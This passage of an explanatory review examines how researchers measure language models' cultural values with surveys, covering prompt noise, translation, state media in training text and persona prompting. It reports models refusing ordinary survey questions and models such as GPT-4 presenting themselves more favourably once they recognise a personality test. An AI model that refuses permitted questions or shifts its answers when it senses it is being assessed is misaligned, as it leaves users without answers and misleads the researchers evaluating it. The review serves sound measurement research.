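A more serious problem is that the ratio divides by the spread between models, so it rises when models agree more closely, even if none of them has become noisier. Suppose twelve models all answer between 8.5 and 9.5 on whether abortion is justifiable, with a spread of 0.3, and rewording moves each by 0.6. The ratio is at least 2, so every model fails, even though all of them are clearly far from a country that averages 2. Adding a few models with unusual answers would widen the spread and make the others look more reliable. The ratio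 shows whether researchers can use the survey to tell models apart. To find out whether they can use it to place a model near one country and not another, they should divide by the spread between countries.

The ratio also describes a single answer to a single prompt. Averaging over ten prompt versions with independent effects divides the prompt noise by √10, so a noise of 1.0 becomes about 0.32. The positions in the table are such averages, so they are steadier than the individual answers. But averaging doesn't remove an effect that all ten versions share, such as their tone.

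Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, more than half the distance Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, moved by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved models towards self-expression and secular values. The combative instructions may have done more than change the tone, since asking for a bold or decisive answer could make a model less likely to choose the middle of a scale.

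When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one to 25 of the 29 other prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad call such changes "sign flips", but they counted any difference, including one between 8 and 9. The count may also be high because the first prompt produced an unusual answer. The standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale is a better measure of how much the answers varied, and it suggests that Claude usually moved by a point or two rather than crossing from one side of the scale to the other.

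### Refusals are not random gaps

Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT-7B could not be placed on the map because of refusals, and other models' answers also had gaps. On the God and abortion items, Mistral-7B gave a usable answer to only 18 of the 30 prompts. GPT-4o answered 25 of 30 on God and on national pride, and answered most of the other questions every time. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute refusals to safety training, which discourages models from giving opinions on sensitive subjects.

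The sensitivity of the questions can't fully explain the refusals. AceGPT-7B gave a usable answer about happiness in only 6 of 30 prompts, and few people find that question sensitive. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal whenever their software couldn't read it, so the total may include badly formatted answers and replies that an AI has no feelings.

Refusals also depended on chance. Llama 3.1 8B never answered the question on homosexuality at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it answered in 3 of 10 runs. AceGPT-7B answered the question on national pride in 5 of 10 runs. At temperature zero, a model that is only slightly more likely to refuse than to give any other reply looks the same as one that never answers.

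A reply that doesn't fit the answer format may still contain a position. Röttger and colleagues read 100 invalid replies to the Political Compass Test. Almost all stressed that an AI has no opinions, but 63 also argued both sides and 22 argued one. Only 6 refused to answer. More forceful prompts didn't reliably produce valid answers. Llama 2 models stopped giving them when the prompt added that the user would lose their job without one, and the GPT-4 models gave hardly any however forceful the prompt was.

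Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make the answers noisier. AceGPT-7B often refused the original question, which asked how important God is in the respondent's life, so Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" instead. The reworded item was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95 and abortion became the noisiest item.

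### What survives

In the standard tone, all ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expression half, including the four from Chinese developers. The other two tones tended to move models further in that direction, so this result is much more reliable than any model's exact position. The order of the models is less reliable. A change of tone could easily reverse the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma2-2B, which are only 0.4 units apart. GPT-4o-mini is almost five units further toward self-expression than either, about twice the largest shift that tone produced in any model.

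The results from the ten models on the same side are not independent, though. Three of the models belong to one family and two to another, and the training texts of all ten probably overlap a great deal. All ten also answered in English.

Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the pattern reflects a ten-question English survey more than the training text. They point out that Chinese models don't move towards China, and that the Arabic model has no position. But Chinese developers train on large amounts of English text too, so their models' position doesn't rule out the usual explanation. The survey format can't be the only cause, because Pourdavood found that Claude Sonnet 4 usually took similar positions when it gave advice in ordinary prose.

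### Checks a study should run

Most of these problems are cheap to detect. Ten questions in ten wordings, two option orders and two answer formats, with 20 runs of each, come to 8,000 short queries per model. A study that names the population a model resembles should:

- fix the questions, prompts and scoring before collecting any answers, as Khan and colleagues recommend, and publish them all;
- reverse the order of the options, and change their letters or numbers separately;
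- keep the survey's original question but vary the instructions around it, in at least two tones;
- repeat each prompt at the temperature people actually use, and report the spread along with the average;
- ask each question both with and without a neutral option;
- report refusals question by question, separately from unreadable replies, and never fill the gaps with the midpoint of the scale;
- compare the noise with the differences between countries as well as between models;
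- score individual people in the same way as the model, to see how close a real citizen would come;
- show whether the nearest country stays the same across all these variations, and name a group of countries if it doesn't;
- collect some answers in free text, and limit the claim to the settings tested, as Röttger and colleagues advise.

Nguyen and Ahmad would go further and drop every item with a ratio above 1 before interpreting a model's position. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten items per model. Different models would lose different items, so their positions would no longer be comparable, and more than half of the models would lose the question on abortion. Keeping the noisy items and showing the uncertainty around each position avoids both problems.

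## Translation and whether a question means the same thing to a model

Translating a question replaces every word in it, so it can change a model's answer for the same reasons that rewording the question in English can. It can also change the question's meaning. Even a perfect translation may make little sense when put to a model, because survey researchers wrote the original for respondents who have a country, a past and free time.

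### A phrase that changes in translation

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks how justifiable "having casual sex" is. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which tested ten models in 11 languages, found that the official translations are more specific. The German version asks about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version about sex outside marriage. Someone who accepts sex between unmarried partners but disapproves of one-night stands would give a lower rating in German than in Arabic.

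Translating the text back into English (back-translation) exposes changes in meaning that visibly alter the returned wording, but it can miss changes in connotation. Survey researchers therefore aim for functional equivalence, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answer in either language, even if the wording has to be quite different.

Bilingual people can help check whether a translated question keeps its meaning, since they usually score about the same on a psychological scale in both of their languages, according to *AIPsychoBench* (2025). Models' scores are less stable, differing by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item in work cited by *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). Such a difference could come from the translation or from the text the model learned from in each language, so a model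 is a poor substitute for a bilingual person when checking a questionnaire.

Whether a flawed translation matters depends on the comparison. A researcher who compares a model with Germans should use the official German wording, flaws included, because the Germans answered that question. But if the same model gives more permissive answers in Arabic than in German, the reason may be that the two translations differ in meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* kept the official wordings and had native speakers correct machine translations of everything else. Only one of the 16 earlier multilingual studies it reviews had native speakers correct machine translations.

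### Does a language bring its speakers' values?

A model that learned its values from text might have learned Danish values from Danish text. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, using three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Danish and Dutch are good test cases because each is used mainly in one country. If a model's answers in Danish match those of Danes, the Danish text is the likely cause, whereas a match with Americans is more likely to come from the later stages of training, which are mostly in English.

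The team first examined whether models that are better at a language also match its speakers better. Their regression was, in simplified form,

alignment = model's baseline + *b* × consistency + *c* × language skill + error.

Alignment is the correlation between the model's and the population's support for a range of topics. Consistency is the correlation between the model's repeated answers, and language skill is its average score on tests of ability in that language. Each model has its own baseline, and *c* has a separate value for each company and language.

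For Gemma, *c* was positive in all four languages. For OpenAI's models it was 0.11 in English, almost zero in Danish and −0.19 in Dutch, so the models that were better at Dutch matched the Dutch less well. With only three models per company, one unusual model could easily determine such a result.

Consistency had a much clearer effect (*b* = 0.62). Some of this effect is arithmetical, because random variation in a set of answers lowers its correlation with anything else. Suppose a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.3 and a country's repeated samples at 0.75. Even if the model's underlying opinions matched the country's perfectly, the expected correlation between their answers would be only √(0.3 × 0.75) = 0.47. The best alignment scores in the study were around 0.4, so they may understate how similar the opinions were.

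A second regression compared each model's answers with both American and local values:

alignment = baseline + effect of model and language + extra effect if the comparison is with Americans + error.

The extra effect, which had a separate value for each model in each language, favoured the United States for all six models in English, five in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. In English, the alternative was English-speaking countries in general. Random variation in a model's answers lowers both of its scores, so this comparison is more trustworthy than the scores. But the models were simulating the replies of ten random people, so a Dutch answer that resembles American opinion may be a bad guess about Dutch opinion.

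### Language and nationality tested separately

*LLMs and Cultural Values* separated the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of naming a nationality. Between November 2024 and April 2025, it tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on 39 WVS questions and Hofstede's 24 questions. One prompt was in the local language and told the model to answer as a human. A second was in the local language and named a nationality, and a third was in English and named the nationality.

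For each question, the study correlated a model's answers for the 11 countries with the real national averages. On the WVS questions, the average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.38 with the local language and a nationality, and 0.44 with a nationality in English. On Hofstede's dimensions, the corresponding averages were 0.10, 0.28 and 0.53. Eleven countries are too few for any single correlation to be precise, but the three conditions ranked in the same order on both surveys and for nearly every model.

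Using the local language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but the changes had little to do with how the populations differ. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the standard deviation between countries was 59% of the mean for people but only 10% for models answering in different languages.

The study also compared whole profiles by correlating answers across 23 WVS questions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the correlation with the country itself, then the correlation with Germany.

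| Country and language | Local language only | Local language and nationality | English and nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.26 / 0.69 | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.39 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.76 |
| China, Chinese | 0.38 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.43 / 0.75 |
| India, Hindi | 0.25 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.20 / 0.67 |
| Iran, Farsi | 0.30 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.63 | 0.42 / 0.63 |

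Models that answered in Arabic were therefore much closer to Germans than to Egyptians. Among these five countries, only the English prompt that named Egyptian nationality reversed the order. For China and India, the local language worked better than English when the prompt also named the nationality, so the advantage of English depends on which correlation one uses.

### Whose text a model learns from

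Even a model that learned its opinions entirely from Chinese text might not have learned what Chinese people think. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. There were about 41 times as many of these documents as there were documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

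To test the effect of such text, the team trained Llama 2 13B further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read both answers in one language, without knowing which prompt had produced each, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government in 75% of cases. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

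Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models tended to describe a country's government more favourably in the local language than in English when the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and such countries differ from the others in many ways, but the training experiment makes state media a plausible cause.

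These questions were about leaders and institutions, but some governments also restrict what people may publish on other subjects that value surveys cover, such as gay rights. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, notes that Russian law effectively criminalises public disagreement with the state on this subject. Russian web text therefore over-represents the state's view. The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

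### Trolley problems in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used moral dilemmas instead of survey questions. Their human data came from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people online decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions, and the team used data from the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They wrote 460 such dilemmas in English, used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

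They summarised each set of decisions as six shares: how often the decisions spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over people of lower status. They measured the distance between a model and a population as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their shares. The maximum is √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, had an average distance below 0.6. A distance of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 percentage points on each share.

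Most models did no worse in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human preferences was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Confusion can lower this distance, because a model that only half understands a dilemma will spare each side about half the time, and people are fairly evenly divided on some of these choices. The scores therefore don't show that the model understands Luxembourgers better than Spaniards. GPT-4o-mini scored badly largely because it nearly always made the same choice, such as sparing humans over pets every time.

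Translation errors and ordinary sensitivity to wording may also explain part of the variation between languages. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas in 14 languages, two Llama 3 models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions in only 76% of cases.

### Why a language is a poor stand-in for a country

The Moral Machine data are sorted by country and the models' answers by language, so Jin and colleagues had to match languages to countries. For a country with several languages, they averaged the distances for those languages, weighted by how many people speak each. This doesn't help when countries share a language. As the team acknowledges, the United States and Britain are compared with the same English answers, and Spain and Mexico with the same Spanish ones.

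A model that always gives the same answer about abortion in Spanish can't match both Spain and Guatemala if their people disagree. A good match with one would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything from that country. Arabic adds a difficulty because people from Morocco to Iraq write a formal language that differs from what they speak at home. *LLMs and Cultural Values* had to pair Arabic with Egypt for the WVS and with a group of Arab countries for Hofstede's dimensions. The problem is worst in English, because Nigerians, Indians and Swedes all write it online, and the English text a model learns from is not a sample of any one population.

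Varying the prompt language is still the right method if the aim is to find out what answers users receive, which is why Rystrøm and colleagues chose it. The fair comparison for answers in Spanish is then with the values of everyone who writes to the model in Spanish, rather than with those of Spain's population.

### Questions that presuppose a life

Four of the ten questions behind the cultural map ask about the respondent's own life. A model's answer to any of them could be a description of itself, a recommendation or a guess about people.

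| Question | Description of itself | Recommendation | Guess about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | It has no life to be happy with, as far as anyone knows | Hardly possible, since happiness isn't a position | Most people are fairly happy |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | It has none | People should, or shouldn't, be proud | Most people are proud |
| How important is God in your life? | Not at all, or the question doesn't apply | Faith should, or shouldn't, matter to people | It depends on the country |
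| Have you signed a petition, or would you? | It never has | Signing is a reasonable thing to do | Some people have |

These readings put a model in different places on the map. A model that answered all four questions literally about itself would look secular because it has no God or nation, and it would score lower on self-expression because it isn't happy and has never signed a petition. Neither result would reflect the model's values. In most tests, models fall in the self-expression half of the map, so they probably don't answer every question literally.

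Models may not answer the same question the same way each time. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* asked how important leisure is, without telling the models to answer as a human, GPT-4 sometimes chose 1 (very important) and sometimes 4 (not at all important). It explained the 4 by saying that an artificial intelligence doesn't require leisure time. Averaging the two answers gives 2.5, which would suggest a moderate interest in leisure that neither answer expresses. The other models behaved similarly, so the study left these prompts out of its analysis of values.

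When the prompt specified no perspective, 90% of replies fitted the answer scale, compared with 97% when it named a nationality in English. The question on national pride had the fewest usable replies. Hofstede's questionnaire also asks about the respondent's health and nervousness. Zhong and colleagues entered a neutral 3 where answers to those questions were missing, so every model has a score, but the researchers supplied some of the answers.

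Questions about other people's conduct are easier to defend. A model can judge whether divorce is justifiable without having a body or being married, and users do ask for such judgements. When a question is ambiguous, researchers could ask three explicit versions of it, about the model itself, what people should do, and what most people would say, then check which version's answer is closest to the original one.

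### Recognising the questionnaire

People often describe themselves more favourably when they know someone is assessing them. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same tendency in models, using a 100-item personality questionnaire and varying the number of questions in each prompt. When a prompt contained five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

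As the number of questions rose from one to 20, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, open and agreeable. On a five-point scale, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people, a very large effect. Showing GPT-4 one question and telling it that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five questions. This supports the idea that recognizing the test causes the shift. Paraphrasing the questions and changing their order made little difference. Wording every question in reverse, so that agreement meant less of the trait, roughly halved the effect.

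The answers to single questions aren't necessarily the honest ones. Most of GPT-4's scores in that condition were close to 3, the midpoint, so it may have been noncommittal.

Most value studies ask one question per conversation, which should reduce the effect, but models may still recognise some individual questions. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including Schwartz's. When they removed a key word from an item, GPT-5 restored it 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39%. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.47, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

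Some of this may be comprehension rather than memorization. Anyone who reads "I worry about things" can work out which trait it measures. Han and colleagues gave models only a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked them to reconstruct the item. On average, the reconstructions were no closer to the real item than a short definition of the trait was. GPT-5 did better, so the newest models may have memorized more.

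Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The scores shifted a lot on ordinary rating scales. They shifted much less when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements, and those answers still largely recovered the intended personalities. The experiment shows how easily scores shift when a model is asked to make a good impression, but it doesn't measure how far they shift without that request.

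People disagree about which answers to questions about values are desirable. Saying that God is very important makes a good impression in Cairo but seems rather odd in Stockholm. If a model has learned a mostly Western idea of what makes a good impression, answers that it gives for that reason will look like Western values, and a questionnaire can't be used to distinguish the two.

### Testing measurement invariance in models

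Measurement invariance means that a question relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group. This condition applies to models as well as countries, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies it as the basic assumption behind giving human tests to models. To check this assumption, researchers need several questions about each trait and answers from many people and many models. They then estimate the loadings and intercepts separately for people and models and compare them, as *Position* (2025) explains. A statistically significant difference means that the same score doesn't indicate the same level of the trait in both groups.

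Asking one model the same questions repeatedly doesn't provide the necessary data, because its runs differ only by chance. Having one model play many people produces more variation, but the test then measures how the model portrays those people.

Models have failed such tests on personality. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* summarizes a study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. Some scales looked reliable, but the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, their answers didn't group into the five traits, and the usual statistical model fitted those answers badly.

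Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how that can happen. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people, using the equation

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error.

Here *x* is the answer, *m* the midpoint of the scale, *θ* the trait and *b* a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the question. *k* is 1 for "I worry about things" and −1 for "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, a calm person with a *θ* of 2 and no bias answers 2 to the first and 4 to the second. A model with a *θ* of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both, so it appears both to worry a lot and to keep its cool.

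The averages for the two kinds of statement should correlate negatively. Among people they did, at between −0.69 and −0.82, but among models the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to bias, compared with 9% to 16% between people. Those shares describe differences between respondents, so if all the models have similar personalities, bias can account for most of the variation between them without being large in any one model. The ten commercial models were less biased than the 46 open ones, but more biased than people.

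The bias also went in both directions, so a tendency to give answers that make a good impression can't explain all of it. Such a bias could easily distort a value survey. On the WVS questions about what is justifiable, 10 always means "always justifiable", so a model that tends to pick high numbers will look permissive. Researchers can check for this by comparing its answers across questions. In Pourdavood's test, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 10 on homosexuality and 1 on the death penalty, which a general tendency to pick high numbers can't explain.

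The tests by Dorner's and Meyer's teams covered personality and attitudes to risk, so they don't show whether value questions work the same way for models as they do for people. Religion would be a good first topic to test, because surveys ask both how important God is and how often the respondent prays. People's answers to the two questions are correlated, but a model could rate God as important because it thinks faith is good for people and then answer, accurately, that it never prays.

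## Asking a model to answer as a member of a population

Researchers who want a model to answer as an Egyptian usually tell it that it is Egyptian. This method, called persona prompting, is the usual test of a model's steerability. The simplest prompts name only a country, while others describe a person's circumstances or values.

### From a country's name to a person

For each of 107 countries and territories, Tao and colleagues told five GPT models that they were an average human being born and living there, then asked them the ten questions behind the cultural map. The prompt gives no information about the country except its name, so the model has to supply the rest from its training. It also describes only the average person in each country.

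Adding demographic details to a prompt lets it describe different Egyptians. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) gave the model six facts about each of a set of real WVS respondents: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. One persona was a married man of 46 from Fayoum, with higher education, who considered himself lower middle class. The team matched 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans who had the same details apart from region, and compared the model's answers with the real people's. They left out questions that both members of a pair had answered identically, because those can't show whether the model distinguishes the two countries.

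Their "anthropological" prompt adds instructions to consider how insiders and outsiders see a question, to take account of cultural context, personal experience, class, age, place and the exact wording, and to avoid ranking cultures. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning before it chooses an answer. With GPT-3.5 and the Egyptian personas, this raised exact matches from 24.4% to 28.4%, and a score that gives partial credit for near misses from 0.483 to 0.510. The gains were larger for personas with less education or from lower social classes, which the models had matched worst.

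These are small gains from a low base, since random guessing would get 25% on questions with four options. The anthropological prompt also asked for reasoning, while the ordinary prompt asked only for an answer, so the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than the anthropology.

Describing a population's values in the prompt is more direct than describing its members' circumstances. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, wrote profiles of four countries from their average WVS answers. They had three small open models choose between two courses of action in invented situations, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The profiles worked better than the countries' names alone, especially for Vietnam and India. However, the situations covered the same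 ten values as the map, so the test partly measured whether a model could apply the information in the prompt.

### How far a country's name helps

Naming the country in the prompt brought all five models that Tao and colleagues tested closer, on average, to the real national positions on the cultural map.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that got closer |
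|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The prompt can greatly improve the match, as it did for Jordan, where GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it made the match worse for more than a quarter of countries. With GPT-4o, the distance increased most for Finland, from 0.20 to 2.43. It also grew by more than 2 units each for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland, and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan.

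Asking GPT-4o to answer as someone from one of the four European countries could improve the match only slightly, because its default answers were already close to theirs. To imitate a Finn well, it should have barely changed its answers, but they moved at least 2.2 units and ended up as far from those of real Finns as its default answers had been from the average country's. The distances don't show which way the answers moved, so exaggerating Finnish values is only one possible explanation. Taiwan's result is harder to explain, because the default answers left plenty of room for improvement there.

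Later studies found similar effects in other models. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on open models, and country prompts still helped. Prompts optimized by software usually worked better than handwritten ones.

Newer models aren't necessarily easier to steer. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to six models and added up each model's differences from the United States, and separately from China, on all six dimensions. They counted a total of up to 90 as a strong match and up to 120 as a soft one. GPT-4o reached a soft match with China, at 114.75, when told in English to answer as a Chinese person. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 never matched China even softly, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese and whether or not it named China.

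A prompt can also change a model's answers a lot without bringing them much closer to the population's. When GPT-5.4 answered as a person from a named country in Wedgwood and colleagues' test, its answers moved by 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their distance from the human answers shrank by only about a sixth of that. Across the four models, answers improved mostly on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

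### Personas built from real people's values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) described individuals' values instead of a whole country's. The researchers sampled real WVS respondents and turned each person's answers to the ten map questions into sentences beginning with "You". A model then answered 35 other WVS questions as each person, and the researchers averaged the results for the country.

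The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten countries, nine of them from the edges of the cultural map. The error is the gap between the simulated and real national averages, divided by the range of the answer scale. An error of 0.1 is therefore 0.9 points on a question that runs from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Sweden | Ghana | Jordan |
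|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human, no country | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Country only | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.174 | 0.170 |
| Demographic persona | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.175 | 0.167 |
| Value persona | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.121 | 0.125 |

Naming the country again improved the answers for Jordan and Ghana but worsened them for Iceland and Sweden. Demographic details removed that harm but brought almost no further improvement for Jordan or Ghana. Value personas worked best in all ten countries and reduced the gap in error between Jordan and Britain from 0.089 to 0.039.

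Much of this improvement comes from the survey data in the prompt and not from what the model learned about Ghana in training. Some of the 35 questions are also closely related to the ten. How important religion is to someone is easy to predict from how important God is to them, and someone who has signed a petition is more likely to have joined a boycott. The researchers compared their method with other prompts, but not with an ordinary statistical prediction from the same ten answers. That comparison would show how much the language model contributes. The method also works only where a values survey already exists, so its main use is to estimate answers to new questions.

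### Too little disagreement

A simulation can match a population's average answer and still represent the population poorly. For example, a model that always gives a middling answer can match the average of a deeply divided country. In Abels and colleagues' test, the simulated answers varied much less than people's, even with value personas.

Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also pulls a lopsided average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with

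*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) · exp(*β* *r*ₖ),

where *p*ₖ is the model's original probability for option *k*, *r*ₖ is the option's number and *q*ₖ is the adjusted probability. A higher *T* flattens the distribution, and *β* tilts it back until the average is what it was before. They chose *T* for each question using the human answers to all the others, and the adjusted distributions were much closer to the human ones. The correction restores the amount of disagreement but adds no information about who disagrees.

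Further training can make the problem worse. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on the WVS answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer as 80 other people from each country, each described by nationality and six demographic details. They measured alignment as the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a model's answer and the real person's. They measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between the answers of personas from different countries.

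| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 | 37.9 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39% to 42% | 48% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

Average alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent the drop in diversity. Alignment also fell for some of the simulated people. For one Nigerian persona, a Qwen model's alignment dropped from 51.5 to 37.6.

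The alignment score favours flattening, since it can rise just because a model has stopped representing the minority. Suppose 60% of a country chooses the first of four options and 40% chooses the last. A model that always chooses the first will score 60. A model that gives the two answers in the correct proportions, but doesn't know which person holds which view, will match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of people and score 52.

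Following the majority doesn't fully explain the fine-tuned models' answers, though. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models falling back on a cautious answer close to most people's views. But always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher, so the models had not found the best single answer. The training set also included only 280 people, and other training methods might preserve more variety.

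### The right shares in the wrong combinations

A simulation can have the right share of answers on every question and still combine the answers wrongly. Suppose half of a population says God is very important, and half says abortion is never justifiable. The table shows how 100 real people and 100 simulated ones might combine the two answers.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| God very important, abortion never justifiable | 40 | 25 |
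| God very important, abortion sometimes justifiable | 10 | 25 |
| God less important, abortion never justifiable | 10 | 25 |
| God less important, abortion sometimes justifiable | 40 | 25 |

The real and simulated people both split 50–50 on each question, so any test that scores the questions separately will give the simulation a perfect score. But the correlation between the two answers is (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.25 = 0.6 among the real people and zero among the simulated ones. Someone who used the simulation to estimate what share of religious people accept some abortions would get 50% instead of 20%.

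If a prompt names only a country and the model answers each question in a separate conversation, the correlation between a simulated person's answers is almost inevitably lost. Detailed personas can restore some of it, because the same description influences all of that person's answers.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tested whether models reproduce such correlations. It compared two ways of making Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, represent ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and older people. One was a persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each fine-tuned on answers from a Reddit forum for one group, such as a forum where people ask Germans questions. Each version answered 193 WVS questions 500 times.

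When the researchers scored the questions separately, OpinionGPT was closer to the human answers for eight of the ten groups. It often overstated disagreement within a group, whereas persona prompts produced less disagreement than the model did without a persona.

For the correlations, they calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers. They then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups, which gives 15,225 correlations, and checked how well the models' correlations matched the human ones.

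| Source of the answers | Match with human correlations, by question | Match with human correlations, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Human averages in shuffled order | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Persona prompting did better here, but both methods were far closer to shuffled data than to a real second sample. A model can therefore get better at each question separately while hardly learning how answers to different questions are related. OpinionGPT's typical error in the correlations between questions was slightly smaller (0.638 against 0.679), so the advantage of persona prompting is not clear-cut.

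These correlations are between group averages, so they don't directly test the failure in the example, which concerns individuals. The ten groups also overlap, since one person can be German, female and conservative. Williams and colleagues suggest having each simulated respondent complete the whole questionnaire while seeing its earlier answers, so that researchers could calculate correlations between individuals.

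Dang and colleagues found that models' answers on some values are linked. When they altered their three models' internal activity to push the answers along one axis of the cultural map, the answers also shifted along the other. This link makes it difficult to adjust one axis alone. They report a similar link in the human data. However, a link between two broad axes is much easier to reproduce than thousands of correlations between questions.

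### Does the simulated population share a culture?

Anthropologists developed cultural consensus theory in the 1980s for questions whose correct answers they didn't know, such as which illnesses a community considers contagious. The theory assumes that people who know a shared culture well tend to agree with one another. Researchers correlate every respondent's answers with everyone else's and look for one main pattern of agreement. The more of the variation this pattern explains, the stronger the consensus. Each person gets a "competence" score for how closely they follow the pattern, so a well-informed dissenter will score low. The culture's estimated answer to a question is the average of all answers, weighted by competence.

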